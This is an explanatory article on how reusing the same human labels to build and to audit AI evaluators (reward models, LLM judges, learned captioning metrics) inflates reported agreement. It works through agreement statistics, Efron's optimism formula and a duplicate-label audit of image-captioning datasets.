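# Reusing the same human labels to train an evaluator and to audit it

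## Evaluators, human labels and what an agreement figure claims

An automatic evaluator is a model that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems in place of a person. Developers use evaluators to rank language models, filter data and supply the reward signal during training. An evaluator's makers need human judgments both to build it and to show that its outputs match what people think. A *human label* is one person's recorded judgment of an item, such as a rating out of five or a choice between two answers. The *building labels* are all the human labels that influenced the evaluator. The *audit set* is the set of human-labelled items used to measure the evaluator's agreement with people.

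Using the same human labels to train an evaluator and to audit it makes the audit partly circular. The evaluator may agree more closely with those labels than it would with a new person's opinion of a new item. The published agreement figure is then too high, sometimes by less than a point and sometimes by much more.

### Three kinds of evaluator

A *reward model* learns from human preferences to give an output a single score, usually so that another model can learn to produce high-scoring outputs. If people comparing pairs of answers to medical questions tend to pick the one that expresses uncertainty, a reward model trained on their choices will score such answers higher.

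A *judge* is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to rate or compare outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reprints an influential prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The prompt instructs the judge to compare two assistants' answers on qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, then choose A, B or a tie. Judges can also check one answer at a time. In *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of harmful social behaviour in chatbots, Claude Opus 4.6 read each reply and decided whether it broke a given rule, such as the rule against unsolicited flattery.

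A *learned metric* is a smaller, specialised model that developers fit directly to human ratings. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines metrics including Polos, DENEB and Pearl. These three take an image and a caption and return a number. A photograph of a dog captioned "a cat on a sofa" should get a very low score.

### How a reward model learns from preferences

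Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons. As Lambert sets it out, every item has a hidden strength, and the chance that a person prefers item *i* to item *j* is *i*'s share of the two strengths added together. If each strength is written as *e* to the power of a score *r*, that chance depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

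Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the model until the choices that people really made become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the average of the following loss over all the recorded comparisons, where *x* is the prompt, *y* with subscript *c* the chosen answer and *y* with subscript *r* the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(y_c \mid x) - r_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big)$$

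The loss is a penalty for failing to score the chosen answer well above the rejected one. The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points, 0.69 if the scores are level, and 2.13 if the chosen answer trails by two points. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

The loss is calculated the same way whether a label records a considered preference or a slip. The comparisons that the model currently gets wrong have the largest effect on its updates, and in some of those a tired annotator clicked the wrong button. A large model that sees the same comparisons many times can learn these mistakes too. Lambert notes that developers most often make a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

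### How human labels get into an evaluator

Training is the obvious route, and it covers reward models, learned metrics and fine-tuned judges.

Human labels can also enter an evaluator through few-shot examples, when a developer puts a handful of labelled items in the judge's prompt to show what good and bad look like. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that the mix of labels in these examples affected the verdicts, but only by inflating them. The evidence for that asymmetry is limited to a single rejection-heavy set of examples per dataset.

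Prompt tuning uses labels less visibly. Someone runs the judge, compares its verdicts with the human ones, reads the disagreements and rewrites the instructions. The practitioners' guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (hamel.dev) presents this as a loop of testing the judge against a domain expert, refining the prompt if agreement is too low, and testing again. Huang and colleagues rewrote their rubrics until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading of each rule. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used 540 human-labelled items to tune the judge's prompt and held out another 108.

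If a judge returns a score from 1 to 10 and the team needs a pass or a fail, the team has to set a threshold. If it chooses 7 because that cut-off matches the human labels best, it has used the labels to set the threshold. Calibration goes further and fits a rule that converts raw scores into estimates of the human label. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related correction, which uses human labels to estimate the judge's error rates and then uses those rates to adjust the share of answers that the judge passed.

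A team may compare candidate evaluators and keep the one that agrees best with people. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) analysed 4,480 configurations of model, prompt and settings by their agreement with human preferences. Selecting an evaluator this way uses the human labels, even if no candidate was trained on them.

People usually overlook that prompt tuning, threshold setting and choosing among candidates use labels, as training does, probably because these steps change no model weights and often leave no record of which labels someone looked at. A workable test is whether different labels could have led to a different evaluator. If so, they count as labels used to build the evaluator. This includes opinions nobody wrote down, like the readings against which Huang and colleagues checked their rubrics.

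### Percentage agreement, kappa and tau

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the evaluator's label matches the human one. Suppose a person and a judge each mark the same 100 chatbot replies:

| | Person: pass | Person: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Judge: fail | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

They agree on 60 passes and 25 fails, which makes 85%. Some of that would happen by luck, since both of them pass most replies. Two raters who handed out passes at these rates but at random would both say "pass" on 0.70 × 0.65 = 45.5% of replies and both say "fail" on 0.30 × 0.35 = 10.5%, so they would agree 56% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the pair has covered:

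$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.56}{1 - 0.56} \approx 0.66$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *MKA* (2026), an automatic grader of professional work agreed with human raters 96.2% of the time, where chance alone would give 57.6%, for a kappa of 0.91.

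Agreement and kappa can differ widely. If the four cells of the table were 84, 8, 7 and 1, so that failures were rare, agreement would still be 85% but kappa would drop to 0.04. A judge that passed every reply would have higher agreement, 91%, and a kappa of exactly zero. Some of the judge validations in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) had a kappa of zero because one rater gave every response the same label. Researchers disagree about how to handle this. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for its deliberately imbalanced validation sets, citing the paradox of high agreement with low kappa that Cicchetti and Feinstein described in 1990. Omitting kappa is defensible if it would otherwise be the only number reported. But when an evaluator is meant to catch rare failures, a kappa near zero is a warning that it may be missing them, and readers need the full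 table.

The choice of statistic can also decide whether a judge passes its audit. The plan for *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), which tested AI-written humanitarian situation reports, required agreement of at least 0.7 but didn't name a statistic. All four judges met this threshold on raw agreement, but only one met it on kappa.

Plain kappa treats every mismatch alike, which is too crude for ratings on a scale. Weighted kappa charges more for bigger misses:

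$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

*O* is the observed share of items that the evaluator put at level *i* and the person at level *j*, and *E* is the share expected by chance. With these quadratic weights, a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses them for its ordinal scores.

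Learned metrics often return numbers on a scale of their own, so matching labels makes no sense and only the ordering matters. Kendall's tau takes every pair of items that people scored differently and checks whether the metric puts them in the same order (a concordant pair) or the opposite order (a discordant one). With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs among *n* items, and *m* distinct human scores, Zhang and colleagues give the version common in captioning research as:

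$$\tau_c = \frac{2(C-D)}{n^2(m-1)/m}$$

Four captions that people scored 1, 2, 3 and 4 form six pairs. If the metric orders five pairs correctly and reverses one, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for a fully reversed ordering to 1 for a perfect one.

### Why papers report human–human agreement too

These figures mean little unless we know how often people agree with each other. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, cite two well-known evaluation projects in which people agreed only 66% and 63% of the time. On similar questions, an evaluator that agreed with individual annotators 85% of the time would be suspiciously good.

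Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) trained an automated grader to imitate expert comparisons in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. This was close to the experts' agreement with each other, which was only 70.8%. The judge in *EUDAIMONIA* agreed with people 86.7% of the time, compared with 88.9% agreement between people. The grader in *MKA* had the highest agreement of the three, at 96.2%, but people there agreed on 99.8% of verdicts, so almost all of its disagreements are probably errors.

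An evaluator can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other, so the human–human figure is not quite the ceiling that papers often call it. Suppose each annotator gives the consensus answer 90% of the time and errs independently. Two annotators then agree on 82% of yes-or-no items (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that always returned the consensus would agree with each of them 90% of the time. An evaluator can also exceed the human–human figure by having learned the particular labels in the audit set, and readers can't tell from its agreement figure alone which happened.

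### What "85% agreement" claims

When a team writes that "the judge agrees with humans 85% of the time", readers take it as permission to use the judge on outputs that no person has checked. The sentence is therefore a prediction that, if a new person of the same kind labels a new item of the same kind, the judge's output will match that label with probability 0.85. Zhang and colleagues similarly treat a learned metric's correlation with human scores as a statement about generalization. An 85% result is ordinary. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found agreement between judges and experts ranging from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%.

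The measured figure estimates that probability, and even a clean estimate has sampling error because the test set is only one sample of the items that could have been collected. With 100 independent items, a measured agreement of 85% has a 95% margin of error of about seven points either way. When Huang and colleagues ran a second study on 180 new items, their judge's agreement was 82.2%, compared with 86.7% in the first. The gap could be due to chance or to the new sample's equal weighting of the nine rules.

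An agreement figure applies only to items of the same kind as those in the audit. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, one judge had a kappa of 0.76 on reports written by professionals and 0.47 on reports written by machines. An audit on the professional reports alone would have overstated the judge's agreement on the machine-written ones.

The prediction also requires that the audit labels, like future labels, were not used to build the evaluator. If they were, the 85% measures how well the evaluator reproduces labels it was built with, and a larger sample of those labels will not correct the problem.

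### Why teams reuse labels anyway

Expert labels are scarce and expensive. In *GDPval*, one expert comparison took more than an hour on average. *GDPval* sampled each model three times on each of 220 tasks and had three people grade every sample, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model, or roughly a working year of expert time.

Feng and colleagues estimated that the 19,500 judgments in one run of their test suite would require about 82,000 US dollars and 100 days if people made them, compared with less than seven dollars and under an hour for a language model. This assumes people read around the clock; at eight hours a day, the work would take closer to 300 days. Lambert describes a preference-data contract of about half a million dollars as one of the smaller ones.

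Audit sets are therefore small. *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests memory in AI agents, validated its judge on 300 answers, and even that required at least two annotators per answer and a third to settle disputes. A team that has 300 labelled answers and still needs to build its judge could set half of them aside for the audit. At 85% agreement, the audit's margin of error would then grow from about four points to nearly six, and only 150 answers would remain for building the judge. Using all 300 for both jobs appears to have no drawback.

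## Why agreement with the training labels overstates agreement with people

The drawback of using all 300 answers twice is that agreement on them no longer gives a sound estimate of agreement on anything else. The argument has four steps:

1. An agreement figure predicts how often the evaluator will match labels that people have not given yet.
2. Agreement on an audit set is a sound estimate of that rate if the audit labels had no influence on the evaluator.
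3. Reusing the building labels as the audit set breaks that condition.
4. The reported figure can therefore be too high.

A team that rejects step 1 and takes its 85% agreement to describe only the 300 answers has no grounds for using the judge on any other answer.

Step 2 is the independence condition. If the developers finish the evaluator without using the audit labels, each audit item is as new to it as any item it will later evaluate. The share it gets right is then an ordinary sample proportion, however the developers built it. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021), a review of ways to measure a model's accuracy, considers a modeller who cheats in training by throwing out bad data points. Testing on a half of the data that the modeller had set aside still "guarantees an honest estimate of prediction error". Statistical corrections for a judge's mistakes require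 the same condition, and they fail when a team reuses the labels.

Steps 3 and 4 hold because fitting pulls the evaluator towards the accidents in each label, such as a tired annotator's slip, as well as towards what people in general think. Those accidents will not recur in fresh labels. Step 4 includes the word "can" because chance sometimes reverses the effect. In about 80% of trials in a simulation from Efron's *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* (1986), prediction rules looked better on their own training data than they really were.

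### Optimism and the covariance formula

*Optimism* is agreement on the labels used to build the evaluator minus the agreement expected on fresh labels. Efron defined it as the true error rate minus the error rate on the training data. For yes-or-no labels the two definitions are equivalent, since agreement is one minus the error rate.

Efron also worked out what determines its size. Code each label *y* and each verdict *f* as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The squared difference between them is then 1 if they disagree and 0 if they agree, so the average squared difference is simply the disagreement rate. Let *y′* be a fresh label on the same item from the same pool of people. Over *n* items, the expected optimism is:

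$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(y_i' - f_i)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(y_i - f_i)^2\big]\Big) = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(f_i, y_i)$$

Multiplying out the squares gives the right-hand side. The terms in *y*² and *f*² cancel because old and fresh labels have the same distribution, which leaves twice the difference between the average of *f* times *y* and the average of *f* times *y′*. The fresh label is independent of the evaluator, so the second average is the product of the averages of *f* and *y′*, and the difference is by definition the covariance of *f* and *y*.

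This covariance is easy to misread. A good judge says yes to the items that people say yes to, so its verdicts correlate with the labels across items, and there is nothing wrong with that. The covariance in the formula concerns a single item. Imagine that the team could run the whole labelling round again and rebuild the evaluator each time. The question is whether the verdict on item *i* tends to move with the label that item *i* happened to receive. If *π* is the probability that a person says yes to the item, the covariance splits into two factors:

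$$\mathrm{Cov}(f_i, y_i) = \pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,\big[P(f_i=1 \mid y_i=1) - P(f_i=1 \mid y_i=0)\big]$$

The first factor measures how divided people are, from zero when they are unanimous to 0.25 when they split evenly. The bracket measures how much an item's own label affects the evaluator's verdict on that item. If no item's label has this effect, the optimism is zero, and reusing the labels does not overstate agreement with people.

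The formula holds for any method of turning labels into verdicts, from a two-parameter regression to a fine-tuned language model. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) gives the same expression for numerical ratings with squared error. Kappa and Kendall's tau have no equally simple formula, but they also tend to be too high when an evaluator is trained on the same labels used to audit it.

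Each trial in Efron's simulation fitted a logistic regression to 20 labelled points. Logistic regression is a simple model that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability of yes. On average, the model agreed with 74.6% of the labels it was trained on but would have agreed with only 65.8% of fresh labels.

### An evaluator that memorises its labels

An extreme case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each person's label on a yes-or-no task matches the majority view with probability 0.8, independently of everyone else's. One evaluator, the memoriser, repeats the single label it received for each item. Another always gives the majority view.

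| | Building labels | Fresh labels, same items | New items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser | 100% | 68% | 50% |
| Majority-view evaluator | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The memoriser matches a fresh label when the stored and fresh labels both follow the majority (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both depart from it (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so it agrees with fresh labels 68% of the time. That is 32 points below its 100% agreement with the stored labels, and the formula gives the same gap. Because the memoriser's verdict is the stored label, the covariance is the label's variance, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and doubling it gives 0.32.

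A team that chose between the two evaluators by auditing them on their training labels would pick the wrong one, because the memoriser scores 20 points higher than the majority-view evaluator on those labels but 12 points lower on fresh ones.

The overstatement shrinks in proportion to the amount of memorising. An evaluator that repeats its memorised label on one item in ten and gives the majority view on the rest would score 82% on its training labels and 78.8% on fresh ones. Few readers would notice a 3.2-point overstatement, but it could easily put an evaluator above an 80% threshold that it would otherwise miss.

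On new items the memoriser has no stored labels and can only guess, so its agreement drops further, from 68% to 50%. The covariance formula leaves out this drop because it compares old and fresh labels on the same items. If people were unanimous about every item, the covariance would be zero and the memoriser would match every fresh label on the old items, but it would still be guessing on new ones. The audit therefore needs items whose labels the evaluator has never used, not just new annotators' labels for the old items.

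For simple models this extra drop can be tiny. Efron put it at about half a percentage point in the simulation with 20 data points. It grows as the number of fitted parameters *p* approaches the number of data points *n*. For ordinary linear regression, *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* cites a result that the 2 in the optimism penalty should become 2 + (*p* + 1)/(*n* − *p* − 1) when the inputs are also new. This equals about 2.03 with 2 parameters and 100 data points, and about 3.2 with 10 parameters and 20 data points.

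Real reward models can come close to memorising their training data. *Command A* (2025), which describes the language model of that name, reports that its reward models memorised so heavily that performance collapsed on a second pass through the same data. *SCAN* (2025), which trained models to score the individual steps of mathematical solutions, also kept to one pass because several passes led to rapid overfitting. Overfitting was slower on human-annotated data but still occurred.

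*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model for five passes on entirely random labels and then tested it on two standard benchmarks. Like the memoriser given new items, the model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, with 53% on RewardBench and 45% on RM-Bench. With the original labels, it had reached 84% on RewardBench. Because the random labels contained nothing to learn, any above-chance agreement between the model and those labels would have been entirely overstatement.

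### Evaluators with little room to memorise

When a team uses its labels only to set a threshold, or trains for a single pass, its evaluator is often too simple to have memorised anything. For example, Efron fitted a two-parameter model to 100 field-goal attempts by one professional football player, to predict from the distance whether a kick would succeed. The model got 31 of the 100 kicks wrong, and the estimated optimism was only 1.2 points, too small to change a decision.

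Efron then fitted the same model to 20 of the kicks, chosen at random. It got 8 wrong, and the estimated optimism rose to 6.6 points. The model was no more complex than before, but with fewer kicks, each one had more influence on its own prediction. Even a simple evaluator can therefore have high optimism when it is trained on few labels, and audit sets are usually small.

Counting parameters is a rough guide even for simple models. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* simulated a logistic regression with 17 parameters on 200 transplant patients. The usual approximation sets the sum of the covariances equal to the number of parameters, but the estimates averaged 23 rather than 17. There is no sensible count for a language model with billions of parameters and one pass of fine-tuning, or for a prompt that someone has rewritten ten times.

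The reply may be right, but the team has to measure the optimism to find out. The team can do this directly by comparing agreement on the labels used to build the evaluator with agreement on items the evaluator has never used. Zhang and colleagues have measured inflation in captioning metrics. Efron's alternative needs no new labels. It generates artificial sets of labels from the estimated probabilities, rebuilds the model on each set and records how far each prediction moves with its own label. About 200 rounds gave reasonable results for the field goals. That takes seconds for a logistic regression, but a reward model would have to be trained 200 times.

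Even then, the method estimates average optimism over many possible labelling rounds, and a team has only one. In Efron's simulation, trials with higher estimates tended to have lower actual optimism (correlation −0.84). Adding the estimate back removed the bias on average, but it could not show how far off a particular audit was.

### Agreement above the human–human rate

It is also a mistake to conclude that a judge must have seen the labels because it agrees with people more often than they agree with each other. An evaluator that always gives the consensus can do this without having seen them. In the example above, it scores 80%, while two people agree 68% of the time. The memoriser matches the human–human rate of 68% on fresh labels because each stored label is just one person's opinion.

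There is still a level that should raise suspicion. If two people agree on a share *h* of yes-or-no items, and each gives the majority view with the same probability on every item, an evaluator that has not used the labels can expect to match individual labels at most this often:

$$a = \frac{1+\sqrt{2h-1}}{2}$$

For *h* = 0.68 this gives 80%, and for *h* = 0.66 it gives 78%. The limit is lower if some items divide people more than others. So if people agree 66% of the time on a task, 75% agreement with individual labels is unremarkable, but 85% on a large sample would be suspicious.

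Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison between a judge and single annotators into a formal test. It asks whether the judge represents a group of annotators at least as well as one of its members does:

1. At least three people label a sample of items, typically 50 to 100.
2. The tester sets one annotator aside. For each item, the tester works out what share of the remaining annotators agree with the judge, and what share agree with the annotator set aside.
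3. The tester counts how often the judge does at least as well as that annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. A statistical test checks whether the judge's rate exceeds the annotator's rate minus an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The tester repeats this for every annotator and corrects for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

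On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six language models passed with some form of prompting. Because of the allowance, a pass means only that the judge is good enough for its price. In simulations, a judge exactly as noisy as the annotators passed with an allowance of 0.2 on fewer than 50 items, but failed with allowances below 0.1.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the method to datasets in which different people labelled different items. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompting technique. Some of that increase may be optimistic bias if the same labels were used both to choose the technique and to test the judge.

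Calderon and colleagues also proved that the best possible judge gives the annotators' majority vote for categories and their mean for numerical ratings. Such a judge does at least as well as every annotator on every item. Suppose five people vote three to two for yes, and the judge says yes. If the tester sets aside someone who voted no, three of the remaining four agree with the judge and one agrees with that person. If the tester sets aside someone who voted yes, that person and the judge tie because they gave the same answer, and the tie counts in the judge's favour. The proof for ratings relies on the mean having the smallest total squared distance from a set of numbers.

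The theorem answers the sceptic by showing that a judge can beat every annotator just by tracking the group's opinion. But the majority vote in the theorem is the vote of the people in the audit, and a judge that had memorised their votes would score 100%. Suppose the audit has three annotators who each follow the wider majority with probability 0.8. A judge that always gives the wider majority's view, without having memorised any votes, would do at least as well as an annotator 99.2% of the time, falling behind only when all three depart from that majority together. No realistic audit could tell these two judges apart. The test relies on the independence condition but can't check it, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that some of their datasets, including the popular SummEval and MT-Bench, may have been in the models' training data.

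Better evidence comes from labels that did not exist before the study. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies and labelled them independently, following written instructions. They gave 13 language models the same instructions. The recent models agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, and the models probably could not have trained on those labels. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 items. The average kappa between people was 0.801 and GPT-4.5 reached 0.806, a difference small enough to explain without leakage.

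When a judge appears to agree with people much better than they agree with each other, the comparison is often unfair. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) found that a judge's scores correlated much better with the average of 16 experts than single experts' scores correlated with each other. Averaging 16 experts' scores removes most of the noise, so the judge was compared with a more reliable target than the experts, who were each compared with one other person.

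He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reran comparisons of this kind with a matched baseline, in which each person is also compared with the pooled opinion of the others. In one dataset, nine students had rated how readable 124 pieces of code were. The judge's agreement with the pooled rating was 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa. That looked better than the students' agreement with one another, which was 0.23, but their agreement with the pooled rating of the other students was 0.40. The judge therefore probably matched pooled opinion less well than the students did, although the gap was not statistically significant.

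He and colleagues also found label reuse in the measure of human agreement. Judges seemed to do especially well on items that people disagreed about. But the researchers had used the same ratings to select the disputed items and to calculate human agreement on them, which guarantees that human agreement will look poor. When a person who had played no part in the selection took the judge's place, that person showed a similar lead. The actual judge, GPT-4-turbo, had a smaller lead on the same items.

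### Faults that have nothing to do with reuse

Optimism is only a gap between two agreement rates. An evaluator can have none at all and still be a bad one.

The human labels may be biased. If annotators consistently favour longer answers regardless of quality, an evaluator trained on their choices will do the same, and so will the next group of similar annotators. The evaluator's agreement with fresh labels will be high, and the certificate will correctly describe its agreement with people. Collecting more labels from similar people can't reveal this bias. As Nakamura and colleagues point out, a mismatch between a model and a human label doesn't show whether the model is wrong, the person is wrong or both readings are defensible.

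Unlike bias, random noise in the labels lowers agreement on fresh labels. It can also increase how much agreement on the training labels overstates agreement on fresh ones, because it gives the evaluator more random errors to memorise. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) traces some of this noise to differences in annotators' expertise, which may matter most in tasks that require specialist knowledge.

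The items may also change. An audit on fresh labels can accurately measure how an evaluator performs on last year's chatbot answers but be wrong about this year's. Splitting a dataset at random does not solve this problem, because both halves contain the same kinds of users and the same models' answers. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) recommends test data far removed from the training data, for example by holding out whole groups of users or all the answers from particular models. That test is harder than the independence condition requires, and an evaluator could fail it even if its original figure was not too high.

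Finally, a judge may favour its own outputs even if it has never used a human label. An audit with fresh labels would expose this if it included enough of the judge's own answers. Self-preference is difficult to measure because a judge that votes for its own wrong answer may be unable to tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge voted for the substitute just as often, favouritism was not the cause. Across 16 models and nine datasets, uncertainty about the right answer accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. Some self-preference remained after the correction. On the instruction-following benchmark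 AlpacaEval, Gemma 2 9B voted for its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time, and 22.9 percentage points of that remained.

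## Audit labels that were copied into the training data

A team can break the independence condition by accident. Public collections of human labels are often built from earlier ones, so an item from one collection's test set can end up in another's training set, along with its ratings. Zhang and colleagues searched for such copies in the three most recent collections used for learned captioning metrics, then retrained two of the metrics without the copies. Training on the copied labels had raised one metric's Kendall's tau on those items by more than five points, on a scale where 100 is a perfect ordering, and the other's by less than one.

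### Three collections that share items

The oldest of the three datasets is Polaris, released with the metric Polos. *Polos* (2024) reports 131,020 judgments from 550 people, who rated captions for photographs on a five-point scale. *DENEB* (2024) introduced the metric DENEB and its training set, Nebula, which was built "by extending the Polaris dataset" to 32,978 images. The largest is Spica, which was used to train the metric Pearl. *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings* (Hirano, Wada and colleagues, 2025) reports that Spica has 333,397 judgments from 2,360 people. A fourth metric, Rigel, was also trained on Spica.

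The collections store their ratings differently. If eight people rated a caption, Polaris and Spica hold eight entries for it, one per rating, while Nebula holds one entry with the average. Zhang and colleagues call an image with one caption a *pair* and each stored entry a *sample*. They compute tau over samples, so a pair with eight ratings counts eight times in Polaris and once in Nebula.

The training and test sets within each collection hardly overlap. But a new collection splits its items afresh, so a pair from Polaris's test set can end up in Nebula's training set.

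### Matching pairs by content

File names are no help in finding copies, because they change from one collection to the next. Zhang and colleagues instead decoded every image and computed a hash of its pixels, a short code that is the same whenever two images are identical. Two pairs matched if both the hash and the text of the caption were the same. Relative to a given training set, every test sample then falls into one of three groups:

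- *duplicated*, if the training set holds the same image with the same caption and a human score;
- *image-only*, if it holds the image but only with other captions;
- *unseen-image*, if it doesn't hold the image at all.

The share of duplicated samples was large in four of the nine combinations:

| Training set | Polaris test | Nebula test | Spica test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris (used for Polos) | 0 | 24.4% | 43.3% |
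| Nebula (used for DENEB) | 50.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Spica (used for Pearl and Rigel) | 68.4% | 0.1% | 2.2% |

The ratings were copied along with the captions. Zhang and colleagues averaged the ratings for each pair and found that the averages matched for 96.7% of the pairs that Spica's training set shares with Polaris's test set, and for 99.9% of those that Nebula's training set shares with it. In one typical case, the same eight ratings appear in the same order in both datasets. A metric trained on Spica therefore learns from the same labels that the Polaris test uses to grade it. New ratings of the same captions would have provided a separate judgment with its own chance errors.

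The Spica overlap is 32% of pairs but 68.4% of ratings, because most of the copied pairs have ratings from several people, while most of the others have a single rating. The share of ratings is the relevant one for an agreement figure computed over ratings.

Matching by content also revealed duplicate images within Spica, whose 75,535 image identifiers refer to only 61,571 different images. The training set contains 39.2% of the test images. Checking the split by file name would have missed this overlap because the two sets share no identifiers.

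An exact hash misses a photograph saved twice with different compression, and exact text matching misses a caption that differs by a full stop, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with looser rules. They counted two images as a match if their features in SigLIP, a model that turns pictures into vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.97. They counted two captions as a match if they differed only in capitals and punctuation, or if their characters were more than 90% similar. The four large shares each rose by less than one percentage point, so exact matching had found nearly all the copies in this family of collections.

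### Telling memorised labels from lost data

The obvious experiment is to delete the copies, retrain the metric and see whether its score drops, but a drop could also come from having less training data. Removing every sample whose pair appears in any evaluation set takes away 42,493 samples, or 13.7% of Spica's training set.

Zhang and colleagues dealt with this through a *difference-in-differences*, which compares the same two models on two groups of test samples. Let τ with subscript *g* be a model's tau on the samples of group *g*. The gain from training on the released data, copies included, rather than the deduplicated data is:

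$$\Delta_g = \tau_g(M_{\text{released}}) - \tau_g(M_{\text{deduplicated}})$$

The part of the gain that is specific to copied samples is then:

$$I = \Delta_{\text{duplicated}} - \Delta_{\text{unseen image}}$$

A generally weaker model should score lower on both groups, and the subtraction removes that effect. Memorising labels raises a model's score only on the samples whose labels it has seen.

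The drop could also come from losing training data that resembles the duplicated test samples. Most of the deleted samples belong to pairs with several ratings, and few have the lowest score. The duplicated test samples share these traits, so a model trained without the deleted samples might become worse at judging such captions. To test this for Pearl, the auditors built another training set by *matched removal*. They kept the copies and deleted the same number of other samples, chosen to resemble the copies in number of ratings and range of scores, but only from pairs that occur in no evaluation set. If the loss of similar data explained the drop, a model trained on this set would do as badly as the one trained on the deduplicated set.

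### Pearl gained from the copies and DENEB hardly did

Pearl reached a tau of 61.32 on the Polaris test set when its training data included the copies, and 57.61 when they did not. These are averages over three training runs with different random seeds. Broken down by group, the gains over the deduplicated version were:

| Polaris test samples | Pearl, released data | Pearl, matched removal | DENEB, released data |
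|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated | +6.45 | +7.37 | +0.92 |
| Unseen-image | +1.20 | +0.18 | +0.59 |
| Specific to duplicates | +5.24 | +7.19 | +0.33 |
| 95% interval | 4.08 to 6.42 | 6.09 to 8.31 | −0.10 to 0.76 |

The matched-removal column is the strongest evidence in the audit. That model lost as much similar data as the deduplicated one but still showed the whole gain on duplicated samples and almost none on unseen images, so lost data can't explain this pattern. It is less clear why its specific gain is larger than that of the model trained on the released data. Training length may be part of the reason, since all three runs on the released data stopped after three passes, while one matched-removal run lasted four and another lasted five.

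Deduplication did lower Pearl's performance in general. On Composite, an older benchmark that shares just one sample with Spica's training set, the deduplicated Pearl scored 1.11 points lower than the released one. The difference-in-differences subtracts about that much.

For DENEB the interval includes zero, and Zhang and colleagues conclude only that any specific inflation is below one point. There is probably some inflation. When they deleted the same number of samples at random, which leaves most of the copies in place, the specific gain was 0.34, and its interval (0.02 to 0.67) just excluded zero.

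They could conclude little about samples that share only an image with the training set, because most of these have the lowest score and are easy for every model.

If the gain comes from memorising, it should grow with more passes over the data. The public training scripts save a version of the model after every pass, or *epoch*, and the auditors scored every version. After one epoch, the Pearl models trained with copies scored 2.5 points higher on duplicated samples than those trained on deduplicated data. Their lead grew steadily, to about 7.3 points after three epochs and 10.4 after five, though the last figure compares only one run on each side because the others had already stopped. On all other Polaris test samples, every version of every model stayed within half a point. For DENEB, the gap on duplicated samples appeared in the first few epochs and remained below one point.

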